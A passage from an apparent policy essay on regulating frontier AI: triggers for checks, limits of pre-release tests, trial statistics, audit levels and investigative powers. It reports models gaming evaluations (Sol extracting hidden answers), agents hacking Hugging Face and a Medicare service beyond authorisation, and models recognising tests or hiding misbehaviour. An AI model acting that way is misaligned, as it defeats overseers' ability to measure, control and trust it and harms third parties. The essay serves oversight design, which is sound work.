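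Continual learning could also undermine thresholds based on computing power. Mint's *Who should be held liable for the harms of self-evolving AI?* cites an experiment from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which a small model wrote its own training notes and used them to change its weights. The model went from solving none of the puzzles in a test set to solving over 70%. This suggests that a small model could outgrow the category a regulator had placed it in, although solving puzzles is a long way from designing weapons. Mint wrote in October 2026 that AI companies were not yet shipping models that learn this way. One Anthropic researcher had predicted that continual learning would be satisfactorily solved that year, while the Oxford Martin initiative expected it to take much longer. A regulator can probably leave continual learning out of its first rules, but a law meant to last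 ten years has to allow for it.

A release rule works much better when a developer publishes a model's weights. Publication happens at a definite moment, in public, and before most outsiders can misuse the model. But the regulator gets only one chance, because published weights can't be recalled. People who download them can also remove the safeguards or train the model further, and they have no reason to submit the result for approval. The regulator would therefore have to judge what others could turn the model into, as well as what it does at release.

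### Scope, timing and missing information

Kwon and Casper studied the main American and European frontier AI rules as they stood in January 2026, including the Hawley–Blumenthal bill. They found that all of them could miss internal use, and argue that this comes from an assumption borrowed from product regulation. The assumption is that a company develops a product before selling it, and that the danger starts at the sale.

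This makes it unclear what the rules cover. Some rules define deployment as giving access to outsiders, while others exempt research or cover "extensive" internal use without defining the term. A model that writes code for its successor is doing both research and everyday work, so the company can choose whichever label brings fewer duties.

The next problem is that the rules apply static criteria to systems that keep changing. Kwon and Casper describe a system that a company assesses in January and then adjusts every day in February. By March it may be much more capable, though no single change was large enough to report. Customers want a product that stays the same for a while, but the company's own staff don't need this and can make many variants of one model. Staff may also come to rely on a system so gradually that there is "no single triggering moment".

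That last point does not always hold. Anthropic opened Mythos Preview to its staff on a particular day, after a deliberate decision. A regulator could require other developers to decide deliberately whether to open a model to staff, and to record the decision.

Missing information seems the most serious of these problems, because better drafting cannot fix it. A regulator may have the power to demand code, test results or weights, but it first has to know that the model exists, and it has few ways to notice one used only inside the company. Kwon and Casper argue that under the Senate bill a company could use a powerful model internally for years before anyone noticed, unless an employee spoke up. Regular reports help, but existing laws require summaries, which officials cannot independently check. Nuclear plants, by contrast, have government inspectors on site.

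The small number of companies building frontier models makes this problem somewhat easier, because a regulator generally knows which companies to ask. The regulator is much less likely to know which models they have.

### Other possible triggers

A law could require a check at some point other than release. Each option depends on different people to verify it, and each leaves the company a way to avoid the check.

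| Trigger | Who could verify it | How a company could avoid it |
|---|---|---|
| Start of training | Data-centre operators and chip suppliers | Stay just below the threshold, or build on an existing model |
| First internal use | Employees, or outsiders who can see internal records | Describe the use as research, or widen access gradually |
| A material jump in capability | Independent testers with access to the model | Choose tests that hide the jump, or divide it into small steps |
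| Weaker safeguards | Security staff, or outsiders who can inspect settings and logs | Call every case a research exception, or keep safeguards that barely work |

**Start of training** is the earliest of these, and the only one that comes before there is a model to steal. It is also fairly visible because a large run needs so many chips. But the regulator can check only the company's security and forecasts at this point, as in Salvador's scheme, and must return later to test the model. Developers also make existing models much more capable through further training, which may need far less computing power than the threshold.

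If **first internal use** counted as release, a check on Mythos Preview would have been due by 24 February. Anthropic has shown that a developer can hold a model back at this point, but also that 24 hours is too short for a review. The company later concluded that its review had concentrated on blatant failures and included too few long tasks. A check at first use can also come too late, since the agents in the OpenAI case began to misbehave during training in May.

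This trigger needs a careful definition. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno et al., 2026) counts a model as internally deployed if it carries out privileged tasks, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining the company's core systems, even if customers can use it too. This is better than a definition limited to models used only in-house, which a company could escape by giving one friendly customer access. Kwon and Casper suggest another option, requiring a check once a company has used a set amount of computing power to run a model internally. A regulator could verify that more easily, but a model can do serious harm with little computing power or use a lot of it harmlessly.

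**A material jump in capability** is a trigger more closely tied to the danger. Delaney and colleagues want a risk report whenever a company starts to use a substantially more capable or riskier model internally. Charnock and colleagues suggest reporting test scores after every major internal update or every 90 days, whichever comes first. Both proposals need tests that can detect the jump. Anthropic admitted in its report on Model 2 that its most concrete tests "no longer capture increases in models' capabilities". If a model already gets nearly everything right on a test, a much better one will score about the same. This trigger could therefore fail with the most capable models even if the company doesn't cheat.

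If **weaker safeguards** triggered a check, one would have been due before the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in. The way a company sets up a model can matter as much as the model itself. OpenAI later found that its models' tendency to attack infrastructure could fall more than 100-fold when they ran with the instructions and software of the ordinary ChatGPT product. It also found that its current monitoring would have flagged the behaviour more than a day before the break-in, had it been running on those tests.

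But developers routinely remove safeguards, often for good reasons. Testers need to know what a model can do when it doesn't refuse, and a check before each such experiment would overwhelm everyone involved. A narrower rule might require a check only when a highly capable model has both weakened safeguards and access to tools. OpenAI has adopted a similar rule for itself, and now monitors the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in training or evaluations.

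An outsider would need access inside the company to check whether it follows such a rule. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes giving independent evaluators much the same access to systems, staff and documents as employees have, and notes that the heads of frontier companies have recently committed to hosting them. These evaluators could find out when staff first used a model, how it scored and which safeguards were on. Without that access, an outsider could at best verify the start of a very large training run.

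## What can tests before release prove?

Before release, an outside approver could ask for three kinds of test results, covering what the model can do, how well its safeguards hold, and how it behaves when nobody is directing it. The approver could also ask the developer for a *safety case*, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the model is acceptably safe for a stated use.

Capability tests measure the most a model can do. Testers ask it to find flaws in software, plan laboratory work or finish a long programming job, ideally with its refusals switched off so that a refusal isn't mistaken for inability. A high score proves that the model has the ability, provided it didn't cheat, but a low score is weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because better instructions, better tools or more computing time might have raised the score.

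To test safeguards, people act as attackers and try to talk the model out of refusing or slip requests past its filters. One success proves that the safeguards have a gap. If every attack fails, the approver learns only that these people couldn't get through in the time they had.

Behavioural tests look for things the model does without being asked, such as cheating, exceeding its instructions or hiding its mistakes. Their results are the hardest to interpret because a model may act differently when it recognises a test.

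A safety case combines the test results into one argument. A developer claiming that customers can't use its model to make a biological weapon, for example, would have to cover who gets access, what knowledge the model contains, which requests the filters stop, and how quickly staff would notice someone getting around them. The developer could report hundreds of pages of test scores without mentioning that the filters are off for certain trusted customers, but it couldn't easily leave that out of an argument that has to cover every route to harm.

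The developer writes the safety case and wants it to succeed, so someone else has to look for its flaws. Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 is close to a safety case. METR (2026) reviewed an unredacted version dated 11 February and a revised version that Anthropic sent on 3 March. But nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* finds no stable scientific consensus in the field, so two competent approvers could read the same safety case and reach opposite decisions.

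### Lacking an ability, or being kept from using it

To argue that a model won't help someone build a weapon, a developer can either show that the model isn't able to, or concede that it is and show that safeguards stop it from helping.

Anthropic used both arguments in its September 2026 system card for Claude Opus 5.5. It argued that the model lacked the ability to help with new kinds of chemical and biological weapons, since it differed only modestly from the earlier Mythos 5.1 and still had several of the weaknesses that had kept that model below the threshold. Anthropic treated Opus 5.5 as capable of helping with existing chemical and biological weapons, and released it with the same expanded biological safeguards it had put on Claude Fable 5.

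If the claim of inability is true, it holds no matter who has the model, even a thief. But the testers may not have tried hard enough, and someone may later get more out of the model than they did. A claim about safeguards holds only while the safeguards are on. It doesn't cover stolen weights or the "helpful-only" versions that staff use, and it gives very little assurance about a model whose weights the developer publishes. An approver should therefore record which claim it accepted, because approval based on safeguards needs conditions, while approval based on inability needs a new test when better tools become available.

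Outsiders can easily confuse what a model can do with what its public version does. When testers ran the public version of Fable 5, its safeguards passed some questions to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. According to *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems*, the testing firm Artificial Analysis saw this on roughly 8% of its tasks and counted the older model's answers, so the score reflects both models. Another firm, Vals AI, reported that the public version refused nearly all biology and cybersecurity questions. This is useful information about the product, but it doesn't show what Fable 5 could do without the safeguards. An approval law would need to guarantee testers a version without them.

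Developers also argue by comparing a new model with one they have already assessed. In July 2026, Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 5 was no more capable overall than Fable 5, which it had assessed as posing very low alignment risk. This saves a lot of work, but it also carries over any mistake in the earlier assessment, and the developer may not look for that mistake again.

### How many clean trials are enough?

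Some failures are rare but serious, and a model can pass many tests without showing one. Suppose it fails on a share p of occasions and each trial is independent of the others. The chance of seeing no failure in n trials is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible after a clean record, set this chance at 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

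p ≈ 3/n

This is the 95% upper bound. After 300 clean trials, a developer can claim only that the failure rate is probably below 1%.

| Clean trials | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Failures per million uses at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3 in 100 | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 3 in 1,000 | 3,000 |
| 30,000 | 1 in 10,000 | 100 |
| 3,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 |

Testers need about 30,000 trials without a failure to rule out a failure rate above 1 in 10,000. If one failure occurs in those 30,000 trials, they can only rule out a rate above about 1 in 6,300, and they would need about 47,000 trials in total, with no further failure, to rule out one above 1 in 10,000.

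The formula helps show how much a result of zero failures proves. After the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI built a test of whether a model facing a difficult or impossible task would go beyond its authorised target. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its production safeguards, did so 48% of the time, and GPT-6 Astra 0% of the time. That is a very large improvement on this test, but if Astra had only 100 trials, its true rate could plausibly be as high as 3%, and a company running millions of agents would see that failure constantly.

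Small tests can easily miss rare failures. If a model misbehaves on one task in 400, a test of 100 tasks has a 78% chance of finding nothing wrong. A test would need about 1,200 tasks to have a 95% chance of catching at least one failure.

A computer can easily put 30,000 short questions to a chatbot, but testing an AI on long tasks takes more time and human work. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes a standard evaluation of about 1,000 runs, in which an AI agent works through software tasks over many steps. The runs could in theory be finished in a day, but the process takes at least one to two weeks because equipment fails, tasks need fixing and people have to check suspicious runs for cheating.

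### Why clean trials can mislead

The 3/n bound assumes that the trials are independent, and they often aren't. METR runs each task six times, but a model that fails a task once often fails it every time. On tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. The tasks also resemble one another, since the roughly 230 in the suite come from only about 80 families (METR, 2026).

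Counting related runs as separate trials can make a test look much larger than it is. Six runs on each of 228 tasks make 1,368 runs. If all of them were clean and independent, the upper bound would be about 0.2%. If runs within each of the 80 task families always turned out the same way, the test would in effect have only 80 trials, and the bound would be nearly 4%. The right bound is somewhere between the two, and a regulator can't work it out from the number of trials alone.

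The bound also assumes that the trials resemble real use. Ordinary customers bring tasks that no tester thought of, connect the model to unfamiliar tools and keep it working for days. Attackers are a bigger problem because they look for failures. If one request in ten million gets past a filter, random trials will almost certainly miss it, but a determined person may find it and send it as often as they like, or tell others. For attacks, it is more useful to know how many hours skilled people needed to break through, and whether their method worked on many requests or only one, than to know the average failure rate.

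Scores don't carry over well between kinds of work either. METR (2026) notes that the tasks a model can manage are 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves looking at a computer screen than for software, partly because the models see poorly. Even within research and programming, test tasks are tidier than real ones. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that in October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. Models had reached similar success rates on much longer METR tasks months earlier.

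In that comparison the tests overstate the model's abilities, which is the safer error for an approver to make. Tests of behaviour can instead understate the risk, because a model may behave well in a short test and cause trouble only when it has a long task, real tools and an obstacle.

### Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.6 Sol

METR summarises a model's abilities as a *time horizon*. It pays skilled people to do each task and records how long they take. It then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from that time, and the time horizon is the point where the chance is 50%. A time horizon of two hours therefore refers to tasks that take skilled people two hours, not to how long the model can run.

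To find that point, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it can't. By March 2026 it was running out of tasks that were too hard, even though it had recently enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 and increased the number lasting eight hours or longer from 14 to 31 (METR, 2026). It tested an early version of Claude Mythos Preview during a limited window (The Decoder, *METR says it can barely measure Claude Mythos*) and estimated a time horizon of at least 16 hours, with a 95% interval from 8.5 to 55 hours. Only five of the 228 tasks were at least 16 hours long.

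If a law had set the limit at 40 hours, METR's result couldn't have shown whether Mythos Preview was allowed, because the interval extends well below and well above 40 hours. The previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, had the same problem. Understanding AI reports that its interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, and quotes METR's David Rein calling the measurement "extremely noisy". METR still thought that its suite could pick out a model far beyond the others, so it would have detected a very large jump.

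GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different problem in June because it cheated on METR's tests. METR (2026) counts exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids as cheating. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by Sol than by any public model it had tested with the same basic setup, and its estimate of Sol's ability depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts.

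| How METR treated cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failure, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out of the data | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR trusts |

The top of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. METR didn't consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It still concluded that Sol would not make fully automated AI research possible, because other scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend suggested that the model was not far ahead of its rivals. The inference is reasonable, but an approver who accepted it would be trusting the developer's own scores and assuming that the new model had not broken the trend, both of which an outside test ought to check.

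The test was also not fully independent. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve METR's text, and OpenAI could legally block conclusions that relied on non-public information. METR reports that the review changed none of its conclusions, but warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

In November 2026 METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks, which should help with the shortage. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes the update, and its full title adds that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". In one new task, models design tests for AI systems and METR's researchers grade the designs, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Tasks like this are closer to the work that matters, but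 a computer can't grade them, so better tests take more expert time just before a launch.

### Models that recognise tests

A tester wants to know how a model behaves when it isn't being tested. Fortune (2025) reported in October that Claude Sonnet 4.5 often recognised that it was in a test, far more often than earlier models, and that the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 did the same. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) quotes Anthropic as saying that it withheld the full results of one set of behavioural tests because the model had clearly recognised all three scenarios, and Anthropic didn't trust the results to represent real situations.

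Testers can often tell from a model's written reasoning that it has recognised a test, but this method is becoming less reliable. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview sometimes recognised a test without writing anything about it.

A test before release can be accurate and still not show how a product behaves in use, as Volkswagen's emissions cheating showed. Regulators' laboratory measurements were correct, but the cars were programmed to emit less during tests than in normal driving. Researchers noticed the difference when they measured exhaust on ordinary roads.

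The comparison is imperfect because Volkswagen's engineers wrote the software on purpose, and an employee could explain it to investigators. At an AI company, no one has to plan the cheating. If training rewards good behaviour in situations that look like tests, a model may learn to behave well specifically in those situations, possibly without any employee knowing. Most models that recognise a test probably behave much the same in real use, but the test alone can't show which ones do.

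Testing on real past tasks, as OpenAI does in its deployment simulation, is the nearest equivalent to measuring a car's emissions on the road. Such a test should be harder for a model to recognise, though it can include only situations that have already come up. Monitoring the model after release is better still, but it may find a fault only after the fault has caused harm. The worst harms from AI might not be tolerable in the way that a few months of extra exhaust from a car are.

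GPT-5.6 Sol misbehaved so openly that METR was somewhat reassured, because OpenAI had noticed and reported the problems and would probably have noticed worse ones too. If a later model misbehaved much less, METR might worry more, since the model could have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks that testers can't settle this in a traditional evaluation before release, because they would need deep access to the developer's internal systems. A clean result would then be ambiguous to an approver for the most capable models.

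### Ten working days

Outside testers rarely get much time. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days, used five tasks, and called its evaluation preliminary. It tested whether the model would dramatically speed up AI research at Anthropic, but did not assess the model's alignment or check it against the thresholds in Anthropic's own policies. METR's wider assessment inside Anthropic took 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October, according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026).

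METR's standard evaluation takes about ten working days when it goes well, so a test period of that length leaves almost no time to follow up strange results, which are often the important ones. With GPT-5.6 Sol, the obvious next step would have been to redesign the tasks so that cheating didn't work and run them again.

Tying the work to a launch makes the rush worse. A launch already has many teams working towards one date. If a safety report can hold it up, everyone presses the safety staff to finish, and they usually finish on time by doing the work less well. They could have produced a better report with less wasted effort a month later, or on a regular quarterly schedule. Most of what they learn about one model also applies to the next, so delaying the report by a few weeks often does little harm, as long as abilities are growing steadily and the safeguards have some margin.

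But developers are also most eager to cooperate around a launch, and a tester whose unanswered question holds up the product will get an answer quickly. After the launch, the same question may go unanswered for months. An approver with legal power could also delay the release when a result made no sense, which METR can't do. The losses from delay would grow with each extra week, though, and officials would have to resist the same pressure that the company's own staff feel now.

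More time would help only if there were enough testers to use it. Beth Barnes, who runs METR, has said that it struggles to hire enough researchers despite the money it has raised, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?*. If several developers launch in the same month, a handful of qualified testers must divide their time among them. Under approval before release, the timing of those busy periods would depend on the companies' marketing schedules.

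### What imperfect tests have changed

The tests are still useful, because developers have changed releases in response to them. Opus 5.5 matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every hacking test in its system card. Anthropic released it with a temporarily wider safety margin against attempts to bypass its safeguards, accepting that the safeguards would block more harmless requests. Help Net Security's *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts costs and adds safeguards for autonomous AI* (2026) reports that most cybersecurity tasks now go to the older Opus 4.8 instead, and that Anthropic plans to give verified security professionals broader access. Tests also informed Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4.5 under a stricter set of protections called ASL-3.

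The limits on Mythos Preview were the most drastic example, and a government tester could check part of the developer's reasoning. The UK AI Security Institute found that the model could carry out a complete network attack, though the institute expected this to threaten mainly weak and unprotected networks at first. This finding is more useful to an approver than a verdict of "dangerous" or "safe" because it suggests who needs protection before a wide release.

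In all these cases the tests found an ability, and the developer added safeguards or limited access. Tests are good at finding abilities, since one clear success proves that an ability exists. They are much worse at showing that a model is harmless, which is what an approval seems to imply. An approver could allow for this difference by imposing conditions after a worrying result and permitting a limited release, to be reviewed again, after a clean one.

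Someone also has to understand what a finding could mean outside the test. METR's report on GPT-5.6 Sol, published on 26 June 2026, described a model that went after hidden answers instead of solving the task. The next month, OpenAI's agents, some of them running on Sol, broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers to a test. METR had found the right fault, but in a setting where the worst consequence was a spoiled score.

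## How would a periodic audit with investigative powers work?

METR's testers examined GPT-5.6 Sol, but not the environment in which OpenAI ran its own hacking tests. A periodic audit would cover both. Auditors would ask whether the barrier around those tests held, who read the alarms, and how long a warning took to reach somebody who could act on it. They may need the legal power to compel full answers.

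### Why examine the company?

In *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) propose regulating large developers instead of particular models or uses. The law would apply to a company once its yearly spending on AI research, or on computing power, passed a set amount. They count only five to ten American firms building frontier systems.

They argue that rules triggered by a model's training rely on a measure that keeps proving unreliable. SB 1047, a California bill that failed in September 2024, would have covered models trained with more than 10^26 operations. Shortly afterwards, OpenAI released o1, which improved through reinforcement learning and by using more computing power for each answer. A much smaller version, o1-mini, almost certainly fell below the threshold but beat many frontier models at maths and coding.

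Counting the operations is also hard, because a developer may use one model to write training data for another, or restart a failed run halfway through, and the law would have to specify whether that computing counts. States could easily settle these questions differently.

Annual spending is simpler to measure, though a company could divide it among subsidiaries. A spending rule would also miss a small firm that downloads published weights and makes them more dangerous. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that rules about models and uses still have some role.

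They also argue that regulation at this stage should mainly aim to find out how serious the risks are and how to measure them, because experts still disagree about both. A regulator watching the company can learn things that no model test would show, such as how the company guards secret algorithms or whether an employee could sabotage its safety systems. American financial and insurance regulators already supervise firms because the firms' products change quickly.

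Brundage and colleagues use the term "abstraction error" for an audit that is right about the part it examined but wrong about the company as a whole. The auditors may test the best-behaved model and never see a riskier one that staff use. The company may change a filter or add a tool the week after the test. A model that refuses harmful requests in a chat may still do harm over a long chain of actions, even though each component passed its own test. And a company may protect its public service well while leaving the model's weights easy to steal.

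METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) reaches a similar view, calling periodic assessment of a company "much more promising" for judging misalignment risks than an assessment of one model at its public launch. METR bases this view on experience with both kinds of assessment.

### One audit from start to finish

The auditors begin with the *scope*, meaning the risks and parts of the company they will examine. They need a list of every model in use, including unfinished versions and versions made for particular customers. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to widen the scope during the audit, because a narrow scope lets a company technically keep its promises while the real danger lies outside what the auditors examine.

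Auditors then need a *standard* that defines what counts as good enough. No detailed standard for frontier AI is generally accepted, so they have to combine the law, industry practice and the developer's own *safety framework*, its published rules for assessing severe risks and deciding what to do about them. If auditors used only the framework, a developer could pass more easily by making few or vague commitments.

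The auditors then need access. With black-box access, they can send a model requests and read its answers. Gray-box access adds a partial view of its internal workings, and white-box access covers everything, including the weights. They also need versions of the model without safeguards, records of who approved what, past incident reports, and time with staff. Brundage and colleagues recommend secure testing environments that prevent the auditors from taking the model and the company from seeing the tests and training its models to pass them.

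With that access, the auditors can check the developer's claims for themselves. They repeat a sample of its tests and compare the model they are testing with the one customers use. They can also follow one release decision through the records to look for warnings that somebody overruled.

Auditors can also check how a company used its computing power. Suppose a company runs 100,000 chips for 90 days, or 216 million chip-hours, and its records account for 205 million of them. The missing 11 million would be enough to run 20,000 chips for about 23 days. Idle chips and failed jobs might explain the gap, or the company might have trained a model that it didn't mention. This accounting is technically difficult, and in less thorough audits the auditors have to trust the company's figures.

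The company should see the draft findings to correct factual errors, and the auditors should record its objections and their own replies. If the company refuses access without a good reason, Brundage and colleagues propose that the auditors draw an unfavourable conclusion, as financial auditors do. The report should state what the auditors examined, what they left out, how confident they are and what the company should fix.

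Audit results can be published without exposing secrets. The board, senior executives and, in some cases, the regulator receive the full report, while the public receives a summary that the auditors have confirmed is fair. A finding should lapse once the facts behind it change. Each serious problem needs a named person responsible, a deadline and a return visit to check whether the fix works.

A developer can do some of this work before outsiders arrive. In *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025) explain that internal auditors work for the company but report to its board rather than to the managers they check. These auditors see more than most outsiders and pose less of a security risk. Gomez and colleagues find that conclusions about a model go out of date fastest and cost the most to renew. Conclusions about monitoring and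 access controls last longer, and those about who may approve or halt a project last longest. Gomez and colleagues favour an in-house chief auditor who can bring in outside specialists.

Internal auditors still depend on the company for their careers, and they may find it hard to contradict a powerful founder. Brundage and colleagues therefore don't count internal audit as independent. It is probably most useful as material for the outside auditors, who can test a sample of the internal team's work and ask what the board did about it.

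### Four levels of assurance

Two audits can reach the same favourable conclusion on very different evidence. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers know how much confidence an audit deserves.

| Level | Duration | Access | What the auditors can be confident about | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | A few weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of one system, and a few internal documents | They found no glaring problem, but relied heavily on the company's statements | $300,000–$600,000 |
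| AAL-2, moderate | Several months | Gray-box access to key systems, samples of logs, unredacted safety documents, interviews across the company | They would probably notice negligence in the areas they sampled, but not a sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years | White-box access to all models, authority to examine any decision, continuous monitoring | They would detect most concealment, including large undisclosed training runs | Several million dollars a year |
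| AAL-4, very high | Continuous | All of this, plus tamper-evident records, hardware checks and unannounced inspections | They would detect even a determined attempt to deceive them | Several million dollars a year |

In January 2026 they recommended AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI in general and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced companies. They suggested that "most advanced" could mean, for example, any company that had built a system in the past year within three months of the best then available. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of 2026. They thought that with heavy investment AAL-3 might follow in early 2027 and AAL-4 late that year, but they were very unsure of both dates.

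The costs are small for companies that spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a single model. The greater weakness is that AAL-2 assumes the company isn't actively deceiving its auditors. Guarding against deception by technical means requires tools that don't yet exist. A legal duty to answer truthfully would provide some protection sooner, because employees would risk prosecution if they lied.

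### By agreement or by right

Most outside scrutiny of frontier developers so far has been *audit by agreement*, in which the company invites the auditors and negotiates what they may see. An *investigation by right* is authorized by law, so the company can't end it by withdrawing consent.

OpenAI's arrangements of November 2026 show how much an agreement can leave to the company. It signed up four outside assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reported that OpenAI can in many cases approve each member of the assessors' teams and choose which employees they talk to. It can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty. OpenAI also acknowledged that METR's assessment would be narrower than the kind METR had proposed in October.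 (The parent organisation of Mother Jones is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

The terms give Apollo some protection. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to cut confidential material, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable, and that Apollo can explain how the cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo can't publish a finding based on what employees said unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm it, Apollo may say so. Mowshowitz welcomes the project, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it, but thinks it falls short of Sam Altman's September promise of employee-level access.

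Those terms are reasonable for a contract, and readers will at least know where the gaps are. But an investigator with legal authority could take an employee's statement directly. In the United States, knowingly lying to a federal investigator about something material is a crime.

The inquiry into the Hugging Face attack had tighter limits. OpenAI let two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another nonprofit, work on site for six days. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI's bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reported that OpenAI let them investigate only the week of the attack, although the agents had been hacking through other systems for two months. OpenAI's own report covered the whole period, but in less depth. In Fortune's *OpenAI's reports on its AI agents' attack on Hugging Face* (2026), Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network said people would be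 furious if an aircraft maker limited a crash investigation in this way. Fortune concludes that a regulator needs the power to compel evidence.

Two senators also sent Altman letters demanding answers. Josh Hawley's contained 16 questions, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI faces Senate probe over Hugging Face breach*. Letters like these can get the company to give its version of events, but they don't let anyone check that version against the logs.

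An audit by agreement can begin within days, and engineers may speak more openly to invited researchers than to officials who might fine their employer. A sensible law would let the auditor and the company arrange most of an audit informally, and allow compulsion only when the company refuses. The company would then negotiate knowing what the auditor could force it to provide.

### What each power would reveal

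An investigator needs several powers because each one covers for the weaknesses of the others.

| Power | What it could reveal | What might stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Demand documents | Risk assessments, warnings, and who decided to go ahead | Decisions that nobody wrote down |
| Inspect logs | What models did, which safeguards were on, and when staff first used a model | Activity that the company never recorded, or records that someone deleted |
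| Interview staff | Shortcuts, pressure to launch, and documents the auditors didn't know to ask for | Facts that employees forget or are afraid to mention |
| Test models | Abilities and behaviour, with safeguards on and off | Behaviour that appears only in real use |
| Enter premises | Security practices, hardware, and whether staff follow written procedures | Work in rented data centres elsewhere |
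| Arrive unannounced | An ordinary day, before anyone can prepare | Problems that develop over months |

Logs are probably the most valuable of these for AI, since an agent can take thousands of actions that no employee watches. But they may become less trustworthy. In October 2026 METR warned that AI systems could cover up evidence of their own misbehaviour, and said developers should protect monitoring tools as carefully as their most sensitive security systems.

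American law allows most of these powers, with conditions. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court decided that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if the owner turns them away. They can get one by showing that they are following a neutral inspection plan, even without evidence of an offence. A fixed audit schedule should help auditors meet that standard. A judge can also issue the warrant without telling the company, so the inspection can still be a surprise.

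A few closely regulated industries have weaker protection, and inspectors can enter without a warrant. In *City of Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the Court counted only four: liquor sales, gun dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI companies have no comparable history of regulation, so an agency would be unwise to assume they belong on the list.

Investigators can get records more easily than they can enter a developer's premises. Under *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), an agency may demand records if the inquiry is within its authority, the request is reasonably definite and the material is relevant. Under *Patel*, a business must generally be able to take its objections to a neutral decision-maker before it can be penalized for refusing. Individual employees can refuse to give answers that might incriminate them, but a company can't. Confidential legal advice is also protected, and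 a developer that runs its incident reviews through lawyers may try to withhold more than it should. These limits slow an investigation, but it can still be a strong one.

### When something goes wrong between audits

Some events need to be investigated before the next scheduled audit. On 28 July 2026, METR published a proposal for independent inquiries into the root causes of serious incidents involving AI agents.

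According to The Decoder, METR wants the investigators to start by establishing what happened. They would ask which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, and whether the agents deceived people or worked together. They would also ask whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. Then they would look for the cause, including any part of the training that had rewarded similar behaviour, and judge whether the developer's planned fix would address it.

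To investigate a model's behaviour, auditors would run the same models in similar situations, read complete records, interview staff and search the training data for earlier examples of the behaviour. A more demanding method is to retrain a model without some of the data and see whether the behaviour disappears. METR expects a full inquiry to take weeks or months, so it suggests publishing the basic facts earlier.

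The cause matters because the same action can need different fixes. An agent may break into a server because its instructions seemed to permit it, which clearer instructions might fix. But if training taught it to get past any obstacle, the next model may do the same. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, a post on the Alignment Forum, warns against inferring harmful intentions from a bad action alone. Researchers who have looked closely at worrying behaviour have mostly found benign explanations, so an inquiry could also clear a model of suspicion.

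The breach of an Australian Medicare website shows why investigators need to be able to start quickly. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the events from emails and messages released in parliament. On 19 June 2026, Australian time, an internal OpenAI agent was researching medical spending. After failing to obtain non-public data from one agency, it hacked into a Medicare statistics service and retrieved public and non-public data. The agent was running without the safeguards that public models usually have.

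OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after searching billions of past agent runs. On 10 September the company emailed a public inbox at Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare. Staff noticed the message the next afternoon and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

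Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* reported that Altman admitted OpenAI's procedures "were not up to scratch". Staff also checked the inbox only once a day. In testimony to the Australian parliament, OpenAI and Anthropic acknowledged that reporting such breaches was voluntary, and both said they would welcome a legal duty to report them, according to Reuters' *Australia to mandate AI breach reporting, create regulator after OpenAI breach*.

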